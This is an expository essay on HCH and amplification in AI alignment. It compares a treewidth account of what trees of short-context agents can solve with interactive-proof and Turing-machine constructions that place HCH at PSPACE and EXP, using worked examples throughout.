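# Treewidth and interactive-proof accounts of what amplification and HCH can compute

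## Trees of short-context agents and how their power is measured

HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH") and amplification are ideas about trees of agents from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. An agent is a person or a language model that reads a question, may ask other agents subquestions, and returns an answer. Its context is all the text it can hold at once: the question, its own notes and the answers it gets back. Alignment researchers study these trees because they might give trustworthy answers to questions that no single person could answer. Which questions they can answer depends on what a tree of agents can compute, and the theories of treewidth and interactive proofs address that in quite different ways.

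Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* gives the example of computing 351 × 5019 with agents that can each do only one short piece of arithmetic. The agent at the top of the tree, the root, asks one agent for 300 × 5019 and gets 1,505,700, then asks another for 50 × 5019 and gets 250,950. One copy of 5019 is left over, so the root asks for 1,505,700 + 250,950 + 5019 and passes on the reply, 1,761,669. None of the helpers knows about the larger multiplication, and any of them could have split its own piece again.

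Here the agents are weak only because we assume they are. A document longer than any agent's context is a more serious case, and *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes a language model trained to handle it. The root works out what the agents need to count and passes instructions down through agents in the middle of the tree. Each agent at the bottom counts within its own part of the document, the agents above them add up the counts, and the root makes the final judgement.

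### HCH and amplification

Paul Christiano defined HCH in *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), a post that first appeared in January 2016. It describes a person called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine, so Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, without end. Christiano offered this as the best way he knew to make "a human's enlightened judgment" precise, and acknowledged that it has plenty of problems.

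The definition is circular, and it helps to write the circle down. Let H(q, M) be the answer Hugh gives to question q when he can consult a machine M. HCH is then a machine that satisfies

M(q) = H(q, M) for every question q.

Such an equation can have several solutions, some of them bad. One reader of the post imagined a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same answer. Christiano agreed that the definition does not specify a single HCH unless every chain of subquestions ends, and that someone would have to rule out the bad solutions.

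Chains come to an end only if Hugh behaves sensibly. If he passes each question on unchanged, as another commenter, Vaniver, pointed out, he builds an infinite tower that never does any work. Vaniver's remedy is for Hugh to answer whatever he can and to split whatever he can't. Faced with a mathematical conjecture, Hugh might see that he could prove it given lemmas A, B and C, and ask for each separately. The copy that receives A might need three smaller lemmas, and one of those might be easy enough to prove on the spot. (Language models without special training sometimes start on the tower: in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, the base versions of several models at times handed the original question, word for word, to their subagents.)

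Alignment researchers now call Christiano's original version weak HCH. Its copies exchange only plain text, which can be no longer than a person has time to read and write. Strong HCH adds pointers, which are short labels that stand for a text, or for another agent, of any size. Ought gives the example of sorting a list of a million elements, which would be too long to give to even the first agent without pointers. With pointers, an agent can receive a question that refers to the list as "#1", open the part it needs, and pass "#1" to other agents without reading the rest. A pointer to an agent also lets its holder ask that agent follow-up questions.

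Ought argues that recursion with pointers is computationally universal, meaning that it can carry out any calculation a computer can. In its argument, each agent performs one step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape, so the agent needs to see only the current position on the tape. Alex Zhu, in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a summary that Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, describes strong HCH as agents who talk to one another directly and share an external memory. Zhu draws the same conclusion about its power. He also warns that most people use "HCH" to mean the weak version, while Christiano had come to mean the strong one.

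Nobody can build either version, since both need an unlimited supply of copies of one person. Amplification is a way of training a model towards HCH. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) starts from a human expert H and a model X that at first answers at random. H receives a question, puts subquestions to copies of X, and composes an answer from the replies. X then learns to predict the answers that H and the copies of X produce together. Since X's replies are useless at first, it learns only the answers H can find unaided. H can then use X to answer slightly harder questions, and X learns those answers in turn. If all goes well, X ends up approximating what the paper calls an "exponentially large team of copies of H".

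Training never builds the full tree. Each round contains a single level of splitting, and the finished model need not reason by splitting at all. A theorem about what HCH can compute therefore describes the target of the training and doesn't establish whether a trained model gets near it. In the 2018 experiments, a hand-written program stood in for H in all five test tasks, one of which was to find the distance between two points in a network of 64. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments therefore shed no light on whether humans can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

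Ought's *Factored Cognition* asks whether people can solve difficult problems by combining "small and mostly context-free contributions" from individuals who don't know the big picture. Its thought experiment starts with what you could answer in 15 minutes at a computer. In what Ought calls a one-step amplification, you can also delegate up to 100 tasks during that time to fast copies of yourself. Each copy has 15 minutes by its own clock, but you get its answer immediately. If each copy can also delegate to 100 others, the next level has 10,000 copies, and still nobody has more than 15 minutes to think. Ought left open which tasks, if any, would stay out of reach no matter how many times the step is repeated.

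### Four budgets

Any tree that someone actually runs is finite, and four budgets describe it. Context is the most text any one agent holds at once. Message length is the most text one agent can send another in a question or answer. Depth is the length of the longest chain of calls from the root, counting the root as 1. Tree size is the total number of agent calls.

In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) study a close formal match, language models that call fresh copies of themselves. They bound the length of the active context, the depth of recursion and the total number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model generates. They need no separate limit on messages, because every question and answer in their basic model has to fit into some context. While a parent waits for a reply, its context is stored and does not count towards the active context.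 *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes the same arrangement as a stack of frames. The model reads only the active frame, and a finished subproblem returns only its answer.

An agent's context must be long enough to hold whatever part of the input the agent reads, and Yang and colleagues note that recursion does not remove this requirement. If every agent must read the whole problem, the context has to grow with the problem, however finely the agents divide the work.

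A tree's size can be far larger than its depth. A reader asked Christiano about a tree with ten levels in which each person has a day to think and can send ten queries to the level below. Christiano guessed, with heavy hedging, that this was roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if the agents could use pointers. Such a tree contains 1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10⁹, or about 1.1 billion, calls, which at a day each is about three million years of work. The reader was not convinced, because one day isn't enough for a person to become fluent even in calculus. This objection is about each agent's context and time, and a larger tree does not obviously answer it.

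The tree also needs a way to divide its calls among agents. In the scheme that Ought describes, an agent that asks a subquestion states how much of its own allowance the subquestion may use, and the reply includes the amount used. Vaniver observed that a tree might prove the same lemma thousands of times because it is useful on many branches. Memoisation avoids this repetition by storing each answer and reusing it when the same question comes up again. Ought lists it as a practical saving that doesn't change what the system can do in principle. The saving can be very large, though. A tree of depth 30 in which every agent above the bottom asks the same subquestion twice contains more than a billion calls but only 30 different questions.

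### Complexity classes

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the resources needed to solve them grow with the length of the input, n. Four of these classes are relevant to trees of agents.

P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. Finding the shortest route between two points in a network is in P.

NP contains the problems for which a "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. The usual example is satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether a formula built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not" is true for some choice of values. A proposed choice is quick to check, but n variables have 2ⁿ possible choices, and nobody knows a method that is fast on every formula.

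PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula (QBF) is true. In a QBF, "for all" or "there exists" applies to each variable, and the order of these quantifiers matters. "For every x there exists a y that differs from x" is true, but "there exists a y that differs from every x" is false. A computer can check the cases one at a time, reusing the same memory for each, so it needs little memory even though it may take exponential time.

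EXP contains the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, meaning at most 2 raised to some polynomial in n. *On the Complexity of Recurrence Evaluation* (2026) uses a version of the halting problem as its example. The task is to decide whether a given machine halts on a given input within t moves, where t is written in binary. Binary notation makes this hard because forty digits are enough to write a limit of about a trillion moves, so the obvious method of running the machine takes exponentially longer than reading the question.

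Each class contains the one before it. Mathematicians have proved that EXP is larger than P, but they have not proved that any particular step from P to EXP makes the class larger. Most expect that every step does.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and a computer can quickly translate every other problem in the class into it. SAT is NP-complete, QBF is PSPACE-complete, and the halting problem with a time limit written in binary is EXP-complete. Proving that a tree of agents can decide every QBF therefore proves that it can solve every problem in PSPACE, once an agent has translated the problem into a QBF.

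Evan Hubinger applied this vocabulary to HCH in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020). He assumes that the human can carry out any polynomial-time calculation and that training finds the optimal model. A proposal "accesses" a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, the human has a strategy that makes all of the optimal model's answers correct. This definition does not limit the size of the tree behind an answer, so the tree may be exponentially large.

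A complexity class describes how a problem's difficulty grows with the input size n, not how hard any one question is. In the discussion below Hubinger's post, one commenter remarked that he could solve any SAT problem with fewer than ten clauses, even though SAT is NP-complete, but couldn't multiply a trillion numbers together, even though that task is in P. People run into limits of time and attention at particular sizes. So we need the budgets to work out what the ten-level tree with a day per person could do, and a proof that HCH reaches PSPACE is not enough.

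### Two accounts of the same tree

On the treewidth account, a tree of agents succeeds when the unknowns in a problem constrain one another sparsely enough that the problem can be split into small overlapping groups of unknowns, one for each agent. The size of these groups determines how much context each agent needs, and treewidth is the standard measure of how small they can be.

On the computation account, the agents divide up the steps of a calculation, and each agent does one small step after asking others for the results that step depends on. The unknowns can then be entangled to any degree. Proofs that HCH reaches PSPACE or EXP use this method.

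The two accounts differ on whether the agents divide up the problem or the calculation that solves it. If the width account is right about real tasks, short-context agents cannot solve a densely connected problem, however many of them there are. If the computation account is right, more calls and deeper chains can make up for the dense connections, though the amount of computation needed may be exponential.

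The two accounts come from literatures that rarely cite each other. Treewidth belongs to the theory of constraint satisfaction, which studies how to find values for many unknowns that obey many conditions at once. *An approach for systematic decomposition of complex llm tasks* (2025) applies treewidth to tasks for language-model agents and argues that smaller treewidth allows smaller and more weakly coupled subproblems, but it offers no theory of HCH. The complexity proofs belong to alignment theory. Hubinger's *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020) places weak HCH at EXP by following the steps of a machine, with no condition on how the problem's unknowns connect. None of Christiano, Ought or Hubinger has proposed a treewidth theory of HCH. Applying the width account to HCH therefore combines constraint-satisfaction theory with alignment theory, and this combination needs testing as much as either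 theory does.

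## The width account: cutting up the problem

The width account borrows its terms from constraint satisfaction. *Can You Beat Treewidth?* (Marx, 2010) defines a constraint satisfaction problem as a set V of variables, a set D of values that each variable may take (the domain), and a set C of constraints. Each constraint applies to a few of the variables and lists the combinations of values they may take together. A solution gives every variable a value so that all the constraints hold. SAT has this form, with "true" and "false" as the values and one constraint for each clause. Map colouring and many database queries also have this form.

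### Variable graphs and bags

Helmert's lecture course *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses the map of Australia as an example. The variables are seven regions, the values are colours, and regions that share a border must have different colours. The variable graph, also called the primal graph, has a node for each region and an edge for each border. It shows which variables interact but not how.

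A tree decomposition arranges overlapping groups of variables, called bags, in a tree. Helmert splits Australia into five bags:

- Western Australia, Northern Territory, South Australia
- Northern Territory, South Australia, Queensland
- South Australia, Queensland, New South Wales
- South Australia, New South Wales, Victoria
- Tasmania, which borders nothing and stands alone

A decomposition must meet three conditions. Every variable must appear in at least one bag. If two variables share a constraint, some bag must contain both. For each variable, the bags that contain it must form a connected part of the tree.

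The connectedness condition stops a variable from getting two values. Agents compare only neighbouring bags. If Queensland appeared in two bags but not in the bags between them, one agent could colour it red and another blue, and comparing neighbours would not reveal the clash. When the bags that contain Queensland are connected, agreement between neighbours ensures that it has the same colour everywhere.

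The width of a decomposition is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth of a graph is the smallest width of any of its decompositions. Subtracting one gives trees a treewidth of 1. The largest bags in the Australia decomposition contain three regions, so its width is 2. No decomposition of this graph has a smaller width, because Western Australia, the Northern Territory and South Australia all border one another and so must share a bag. Putting all seven regions in one bag would also meet the conditions, but it would not divide the problem. Computing the treewidth of a graph is NP-complete, as Helmert notes, so people often use rules of thumb to find a good decomposition.

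### The algorithm as a tree of agents

Suppose we give each bag to one agent and choose one of the agents as the root. Each agent knows the variables in its own bag and the constraints among them. It then does the following:

1. It lists the combinations of values for its bag that satisfy its own constraints.
2. It asks each child which values of the variables they share leave the child's side of the tree with a solution.
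3. It crosses out every combination that conflicts with a child's answer.
4. It tells its parent which values of the variables those two share are still possible.

The agents at the bottom have no children, so they can answer immediately. If the root has any combination left at the end, the whole problem has a solution.

Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2010), give an example small enough to work through by hand. Four variables, X1 to X4, can each take the value a, b or c, under these constraints:

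- (X1, X2) must be (a, a) or (b, a).
- (X2, X3) must be (a, b), (b, a), (b, c) or (c, b).
- (X3, X4) must be (b, a) or (b, b).
- (X1, X4) must be (a, a), (a, b), (b, a) or (c, a).

The variable graph is a ring, and two bags cover it. The root holds X1, X2 and X3, and its child holds X1, X3 and X4. The child's two constraints force X3 to be b and allow some value of X4 for every value of X1. The child therefore returns (a, b), (b, b) and (c, b) as the possible values of (X1, X3). The root's constraints force X2 to be a, which makes X3 equal to b and leaves X1 as a or b. Both possibilities are on the child's list, so the problem has a solution. The root didn't need any information about X4, nor the child about X2.

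No agent needs to see the whole problem, because the shared variables separate the two sides. Variables that share a constraint must appear together in some bag. No bag contains both X2 and X4, so they can affect each other only through X1 and X3. Once X1 and X3 have values, the choices on one side don't affect the other, so the parent only needs to know whether the child's side has a solution, not what the solution is.

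To find the solution itself, the agents make a second pass down the tree. The root picks one of its remaining combinations and tells each child the values of the variables they share. Each child picks a combination that matches those values and does the same for its own children.

Eugene Freuder showed in 1990 that low treewidth makes constraint problems cheap to solve. As Marx (2021), in *Modern Lower Bound Techniques in Database Theory and Constraint Satisfaction*, states the result, a problem of treewidth k takes time proportional to

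|V| · |D|^(k+1).

A decomposition needs no more than about |V| bags, and a bag of k + 1 variables has |D|^(k+1) combinations. The total number of combinations to check therefore grows exponentially with the width but only linearly with the number of variables.

The lists that agents exchange can be much longer than the bags. A bag of ten yes/no variables fits on one line, but it has 1,024 combinations of values. An agent with a short context could ask about one combination at a time ("if X1 is a and X3 is b, does your side have a solution?") and get a yes or no. This keeps the messages short but depends heavily on memoisation.

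Agents can also make the bags smaller by guessing the values of some variables, which Helmert calls conditioning. If the root fixes a colour for South Australia, the other five mainland regions form a simple chain. The root has to repeat the work for each possible colour, so fixing m variables multiplies the number of runs by up to |D|^m.

### A chain, a grid and a fully linked problem

A problem might consist of 60 yes/no decisions in a row, with a constraint between each decision and the next. The decisions have 2^60 possible combinations, more than a billion billion. A tree decomposition groups them into 59 bags: decisions 1 and 2, decisions 2 and 3, and so on up to 59 and 60. Each bag has only four combinations, so the agents check 59 × 4 = 236 combinations.

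The agent at the far end reports, for each value of decision 59, whether some value of decision 60 fits. Its parent needs only those two answers to do the same for decision 58. *Structural complexity of CSPs*, a set of lecture slides, gives the general rule for tree-shaped problems. For each value of each variable, an agent records whether everything below that variable has a solution, which is easy to work out from the children's records. Adding a 61st decision requires four more checks, although it doubles the number of combinations.

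If each agent in the chain asks separately about "yes" and "no", memoisation cuts as many as 2^59 − 1 calls to 117.

If 100 yes/no decisions are arranged in a 10 by 10 grid, with a constraint between each decision and its neighbours above, below, left and right, the treewidth is 10. We can get a decomposition of that width by numbering the cells in reading order and putting cells 1 to 11 in one bag, cells 2 to 12 in the next, and so on up to cells 90 to 100. Eleven consecutive cells are just enough to include a cell and the one directly below it. Each of the 90 bags has up to 2^11 = 2,048 rows, for a total of at most 184,320.

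This is tiny compared with 2^100, but the tables grow quickly. A 20 by 20 grid has treewidth 20, and its largest tables have over two million rows. Each cell still has at most four neighbours, so having each unknown interact with only a few others doesn't guarantee small tables. Removing a few nodes must also break the whole graph into much smaller pieces, which isn't possible with a large grid.

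At the other extreme, 100 variables that all constrain one another have treewidth 99. One bag must contain them all, so a single agent faces all 2^100 combinations and gains nothing from helpers.

These row counts measure how much work this method takes, and another method may solve the same problem with less. As Marx points out in the 2021 paper, a constraint problem with only two values and constraints only between pairs of variables is a case of 2SAT, which computers can solve in polynomial time on any graph. With three values, as in colouring a map with three colours, the general problem is NP-hard even if every constraint joins only two variables. The largest tables for the 10 by 10 grid with three values have 3^11 = 177,147 rows.

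### Is low width necessary?

Freuder's result shows that low width is sufficient for solving a problem efficiently. The width account would be much stronger if low width were also necessary, because then no algorithm could solve densely connected problems efficiently. There are proofs that low width is necessary, but they rely on unproved assumptions and apply only in a particular sense.

The proofs have to be about families of graphs, because on any single graph the number of variables k is fixed, so trying all |D|^k combinations takes time polynomial in the domain size |D|. A family has bounded treewidth if no graph in it has treewidth above some fixed limit. For chains that limit is 1, but the treewidth of square grids keeps growing as the grids get larger.

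Grohe's *The complexity of homomorphism and constraint satisfaction problems* (2007) builds on earlier work with Schwentick and Segoufin. The result is that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve every constraint problem on a family of graphs only if the family has bounded treewidth. The proof assumes the conjecture FPT ≠ W[1]. This amounts to assuming that no algorithm can always determine whether a network of n nodes contains k nodes that are all linked to one another (a clique) within f(k) · n^c steps, whatever the function f and the constant c.

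The clique search is a fully linked constraint problem. It has k variables, each variable's value is a node in the network, and every pair of variables must take two linked nodes. Grohe used a theorem of Robertson and Seymour to show that other graphs are just as hard. Their theorem guarantees that deleting and merging nodes can turn any graph of large enough treewidth into a large grid. Constraints on a large enough grid can then encode a clique search. Grohe's result holds only if there is a fixed limit on how many variables one constraint can join.

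Grohe's theorem left room for algorithms that are slower than polynomial but still much faster than Freuder's. The exponent might have grown like log k instead of k, for example. Marx ruled this out in 2010 under a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). In the form he uses, ETH states that no algorithm solves every SAT formula with n variables and three-part clauses in time 2^o(n), meaning time whose exponent grows more slowly than n. If ETH holds, no algorithm can solve all the pairwise constraint problems on a family of unbounded treewidth in time

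f(G) · N^o(k / log k),

where G is the variable graph, k is its treewidth, N is the length of the input, and f can be any function. Freuder's algorithm is therefore close to the best possible on every such family, with only a factor of log k in the exponent left in doubt. Marx conjectured that this factor could go too.

His proof shows that a graph of large treewidth can efficiently encode a hard SAT formula. Each graph variable represents a bundle of the formula's variables, and each of its values represents one assignment to that bundle. A fast algorithm for the graph would then solve the formula too quickly. The construction needs domains of any size because bigger bundles need more values. This suits many real tasks, where an unknown might be a paragraph or a component design rather than a yes or no.

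Later work sharpened the bound. Marx's 2021 paper includes a version that holds for each individual graph. *Conditional lower bounds for sparse parameterized 2-CSP* (2023) gives a shorter proof for graphs in which every variable has exactly three neighbours. Variables in these graphs typically have fewer neighbours than in the grid, but the hard graphs still have high treewidth.

*Known Algorithms on Graphs of Bounded Treewidth are Probably Optimal* (2010) provides separate evidence for small domains, using problems such as independent set, which asks for the largest group of nodes with no edges between them. Each node is either in the group or out of it, so the standard method builds tables of about 2^k rows. An algorithm that replaced the 2 with any smaller number would also beat exhaustive search on SAT, which would contradict the *strong* Exponential Time Hypothesis. Every edge in independent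 set carries the same simple constraint, so the difficulty does not come from a specially chosen mix of constraints.

One result needs no unproved assumption. It concerns bounded-consistency algorithms, which look at a fixed number of variables at a time and reject partial assignments that don't extend to further variables. Carbonnel, Romero and Živný report in *The Complexity of General-Valued CSPs Seen from the Other Side* that bounded treewidth is the exact limit of what these algorithms can solve, after allowing for graphs that fold onto simpler ones. The algorithms are the closest match to short-context agents who exchange only lists of the assignments still open. If those agents must handle any constraints on the graph, low width is their limit. The result doesn't cover agents who exchange other things, such as the results of a calculation.

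### The same limit for reasoning about probabilities

Many questions people care about are uncertain, and constraints that are either met or broken don't describe them well. Bayesian networks are a standard way to model such questions. Each variable in a network has a table that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of its parents, the variables with arrows pointing to it. Inference means calculating how likely a value of one variable is, given the observed values of others.

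Kwisthout and colleagues showed that, assuming ETH, efficient inference on arbitrary networks also requires low treewidth. They measure treewidth on the graph formed by replacing the network's arrows with undirected edges and adding edges between the parents of each variable.

Their proof turns a constraint problem into a network. Each variable becomes a node whose values are all equally likely. Each constraint becomes a true/false node that is true when its two variables take a permitted pair of values. A final node is true only if every constraint node is true. Its probability of being true is above zero exactly when the original problem has a solution. Fast inference on wide networks would therefore mean fast solutions to wide constraint problems, which Marx had ruled out.

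Combining all the constraints in a single "and" node would sharply increase the width, because every constraint would be a parent of that node. Kwisthout and colleagues instead connect small "and" nodes along a tree decomposition, which adds at most three to the width. Both versions express the same problem but have different widths, so a problem's treewidth depends on how it is written. Anyone who claims that a real task has high width needs to consider whether a different formulation would lower it.

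Kwisthout and colleagues describe their result as weaker than Marx's. It applies to algorithms that must accept any network, and it does not rule out a special arrangement of the arrows that makes inference fast on certain wide networks. Kwisthout (2015) restates the result as one about "arbitrary probability distributions" and extends it to finding the most probable combination of values.

### What the theorems leave open

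High treewidth alone does not show that a given problem is hard. The theorems of Grohe and Marx cover every possible set of constraints on a graph, including sets that put a different constraint on each edge. They show that no algorithm can solve all of these efficiently, but some are easy. For example, if every edge of a grid carries the same symmetric constraint and two values satisfy it, alternating those values like the squares of a chessboard solves the whole grid, however large it is.

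The theorems also limit time, not context. An exponentially large tree could try every combination on a dense graph without contradicting ETH, which rules out only fast algorithms. The necessity results therefore don't rule out any problem for HCH, whose tree may be exponentially large, but they do matter for trees that have to be run with limited compute.

### Width as a guide for language-model agents

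*An approach for systematic decomposition of complex llm tasks* uses treewidth from this theory to decide what to show a language model. Its method, ACONIC, first writes a task as a constraint problem. In one example, Alice has to meet Bob and Charlie separately. Bob is free only in the afternoon, while Alice and Charlie are free in both the morning and the afternoon. If the agent schedules Alice's meeting with Charlie in the afternoon, she can no longer meet Bob. Software then builds the variable graph and finds a tree decomposition with small bags.

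For logic puzzles told as stories, the agent builds up an assignment over many rounds. When the assignment breaks a clause, the program finds the bag that contains the clause's variables and shows the agent only the clauses in that bag. The comparison condition differs only in that the agent sees every clause. Completion rates were higher when the agent saw only the bag's clauses.

This method differs from the message-passing algorithm because a single agent keeps the whole assignment and never receives a list of which values of the shared variables still leave the other bags with a solution. When the agent changes a shared variable to fix a clause in one bag, it can therefore break a clause in another. The method tests whether focusing on one bag at a time helps, which is only part of what the width account claims about a tree of agents.

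The version for database queries is a little closer to the tree. The nodes are tables, and the edges are the links between them. The agent writes a piece of the query for one bag of tables, and the next step receives that piece along with the next bag. A final agent merges the pieces.

*An approach for systematic decomposition of complex llm tasks* acknowledges that a constraint solver could solve the logic puzzles directly and that a simple path-finding algorithm could handle the links between tables. Many practical tasks are too ambiguous to write out completely as constraints, and for those the paper suggests mixing logical constraints with common sense. Treewidth can't be measured without a list of variables and constraints, because the graph is built from that list.

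### Does nature have low treewidth?

The width account also requires that the questions we would ask a tree of agents have low width. Dalcy suggests on the forum LessWrong that "nature has low treewidth, thus agents like us can thrive and do Bayes".

In the post, Dalcy asks why people and animals seem to reason well enough about an uncertain world when exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. The example is a chain in which A influences B, B influences C, and C influences D, and the task is to find the probabilities of D. Multiplying all the tables together and adding up the results takes time exponential in the number of variables, n. But A's table involves only A, and B's table involves only A and B, so we can sum out A first, then B, then C. If each variable has v values, the time falls to about n · v². Dalcy describes treewidth as the "degree of interaction" among the variables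 and suspects that some hardness results don't matter much in practice because natural cases have little interaction.

This is a conjecture, and the post contains no measurements of real problems. The post is about inference and doesn't discuss trees of agents. Dalcy acknowledges other reasons why worst-case results may not matter, such as approximation, randomness and the difference between average and worst cases.

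One commenter warned against relying too much on this kind of analysis, since many NP-complete problems, such as finding cliques, remain practically impossible. Someone replied that every NP-complete problem should be easy when some quantity is small, because we can translate the problem into SAT, then into a Bayesian network, and measure the network's treewidth. This seems right, but it doesn't help the conjecture much, because nothing guarantees that the treewidth will be small in the cases people need to solve.

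The necessity theorems give the conjecture only limited support, because they require low width only of algorithms that must handle every possible set of constraints or every possible probability table. The problems found in nature may involve only a few fairly easy kinds, and rough answers are often good enough. The success of people and animals suggests that these problems are easy in some respect, but low treewidth is only one of several possible explanations.

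## The computation account: cutting up the calculation

If every unknown in a problem constrains every other, the problem can't be divided in the way the width account requires. A computer could still solve it in many small steps, and on the computation account a tree of agents can share those steps. Nobody has to find a tree decomposition, because the agents never sort the variables into groups.

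### Setting one variable at a time

Quantified Boolean formulas (QBFs) give the simplest example. Suppose the root receives a QBF with 20 variables. It writes the formula out twice, replacing the first variable with "true" in one copy and "false" in the other, and sends each copy to another agent. If the variable's quantifier is "for all", the root returns "true" only when both replies are true. If the quantifier is "there exists", one true reply is enough. The agents below do the same with the second variable, and so on until no variables are left. The formula then contains only "true" and "false" joined by "and", "or" and "not", so an agent can evaluate it directly.

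To evaluate the formula "for every x there exists a y that differs from x", the root asks one agent about x = true and another about x = false. The agent with x = true tries both values of y, finds that y = false differs from x, and returns "true". The agent with x = false finds that y = true works and also returns "true". Both replies are "true", so the root returns "true".

If we swap the quantifiers, the formula becomes "there exists a y that differs from every x", and the root sets y first. The agent with y = true needs both values of x to differ from y, but x = true does not. The agent with y = false fails in the same way. The agents at the bottom check the same four combinations for both formulas, and the only difference is how the agents above them combine the replies.

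With 20 variables there are 20 rounds of splitting, so the longest chain contains 21 agents, counting the root. The bottom level has 2^20 agents, or a little over a million. Messages stay short because each question is the original formula with some of its variables filled in, and each answer is a single word. Each agent holds at most its formula, the two versions it sends out and the two replies.

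The recursion works the same way whether the formula's clauses link its variables in a chain or link every variable to every other. When all the quantifiers are "there exists", the QBF is an ordinary SAT problem, and a fully linked SAT problem with 20 variables has treewidth 19. The message-passing method from the width account would put all 20 variables in one bag, and one agent would have to handle 2^20 combinations. The recursion checks just as many combinations but gives each one to a different agent, so each agent needs less context.

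Since QBF is PSPACE-complete, the recursion can solve every problem in PSPACE. A tree of this shape can't solve anything outside PSPACE, because a single computer could simulate the agents one at a time, storing only those on the current chain (21 in the example). If the context and depth grow polynomially with the input, and each agent's own work needs only polynomial memory, then the whole simulation needs only polynomial memory too. A tree with polynomial context needs much longer chains to get beyond PSPACE.

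### Handing on the whole tape

Hubinger reached PSPACE by a different route. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* he explains that he wasn't confident about the PSPACE-complete problems and "just did everything with Turing machines". A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a state from a fixed list. At each step it looks up its state and the symbol under the head in a fixed table of rules, which gives the symbol to write, the direction to move the head and the next state.

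A toy machine is enough to show how the agents work. It checks whether a two-digit input is 11, using these rules:

- In state A, if the head reads 1, write 0, move right and go to state B.
- In state B, if the head reads 1, leave it, move left and go to state C.
- In state C, if the head reads 0, accept.
- In any other case, reject.

The machine is clumsier than it needs to be, because it marks the first cell and then comes back to look for its own mark. This will be useful later, when an agent has to find out what a cell contains after the machine has overwritten it. On the input 11 the machine goes through these stages:

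| After step | State | Tape | Head is on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 1 1 | first cell |
| 1 | B | 0 1 | second cell |
| 2 | C | 0 1 | first cell |
| 3 | accept | 0 1 | first cell |

In Hubinger's PSPACE proof, each agent takes the machine one step further and passes its full state, tape and head position to the next agent. The root receives the question "does the machine accept 11?" and asks a second agent what happens from state A with tape 11 and the head on the first cell. The second agent applies one rule and asks a third about state B with tape 01 and the head on the second cell. The third agent applies the next rule and asks a fourth about state C with the head back on the first cell. The fourth agent sees that the next step is "accept" and returns that word, which the other three pass up unchanged.

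Hubinger proves that the answer is always right by induction on the number of steps left. An agent one step from the end can see the result for itself. An agent with k steps left asks about a machine with k − 1 steps left, so if agents at k − 1 steps answer correctly, agents at k steps do too. The circular definition of HCH doesn't undermine the proof, because the chain of subquestions ends when the machine halts.

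Every message in this construction contains the whole tape, so the tape has to be short enough for a person to read and copy. Problems in PSPACE meet this condition because a machine can solve them on a tape of polynomial length. The machine may still take exponentially many steps, in which case the chain of agents is exponentially long. The QBF tree and Hubinger's chain therefore both cover PSPACE, but the tree is shallow and branches at every agent, while the chain can be exponentially deep and never branches.

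### Asking for one cell at a time

A machine that runs for exponential time can fill an exponentially long tape, which no agent could read or send. Hubinger's EXP proof avoids the difficulty by never writing the tape down. The agents ask only two kinds of question:

- After step i, what state is the machine in, and what symbol is under the head?
- After step i, what symbol is j cells to the right of the head? (A negative j means cells to the left.)

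To answer a question of the first kind, an agent asks for three facts about step i − 1: the state together with the symbol under the head, the symbol just to the left, and the symbol just to the right. It looks up the rule for that state and symbol, which gives the new state and the head's movement. The symbol now under the head is the old left neighbour if the head moves left, the old right neighbour if it moves right, and the symbol the machine has just written if it stays where it is.

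On the toy machine, the root asks about step 3. Working down from there:

1. The agent for step 3 asks about step 2 and learns that the machine is in state C with a 0 under the head. The rule for state C and 0 is to accept, so it returns "accept".
2. The agent for step 2 asks about step 1 and learns that the machine is in state B with a 1 under the head and a 0 to the left. The rule is to move left and go to state C, so it returns "state C, symbol 0".
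3. The agent for step 1 asks about step 0 and learns that the machine is in state A with a 1 under the head and a 1 to the right. The rule is to write 0, move right and go to state B, so it returns "state B, symbol 1".
4. The agents for step 0 read their answers directly from the input.

The agent for step 2 needed to know what was to the left of the head after step 1. That is a question of the second kind, and a separate agent answers it. This agent finds out that the machine was in state A reading a 1 at step 0. The rule for that case is to write a 0 and move right, so the cell to the left of the head now contains a 0, and the agent returns 0. A cell further away would not have changed during the step, so the agent would adjust for the head's movement and ask what was in that cell one step earlier.

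Working through an example by hand reveals two slips in Hubinger's proof. When an agent asks about the cell that the head has just left, his rule returns the symbol the machine read there, not the one it wrote. On the toy machine that would be a 1, so the machine would appear to reach state C with a 1 under the head, and the tree would reject an input that the machine accepts. He also starts the machine on a blank tape, so it can't read its input. Both slips are easy to fix. The agent should return the symbol the machine wrote, and the agents for step 0 can read the input from the original problem, which every question includes. Yang and colleagues prove a closely related result with both details right, so the slips don't put the theorem in doubt.

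Messages stay short because the agents write step numbers in digits. A machine that runs for 2^100 steps might use that many cells, too many to list, but its step numbers have only about 100 binary digits. The head moves at most one cell per step, so the distances j need no more digits than the step numbers. For any problem in EXP, both the distances and the step numbers have polynomially many digits.

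The root has to choose a step number without knowing when the machine will halt. Hubinger has it calculate an upper bound on the running time and ask about that step. A machine that has accepted or rejected stays in its final state, so asking about a step after it halts gives the same answer.

Hubinger first found the construction for another alignment proposal, market making, in which one model predicts what a human will conclude and a second model offers arguments to change the prediction. The second model can name a step at which the machine has halted. A commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* sketched a version for weak HCH, using questions such as "was the head in position x at time t?". Hubinger replied that he was already preparing a proof for amplification, and that he had understated amplification's power when he placed it at PSPACE.

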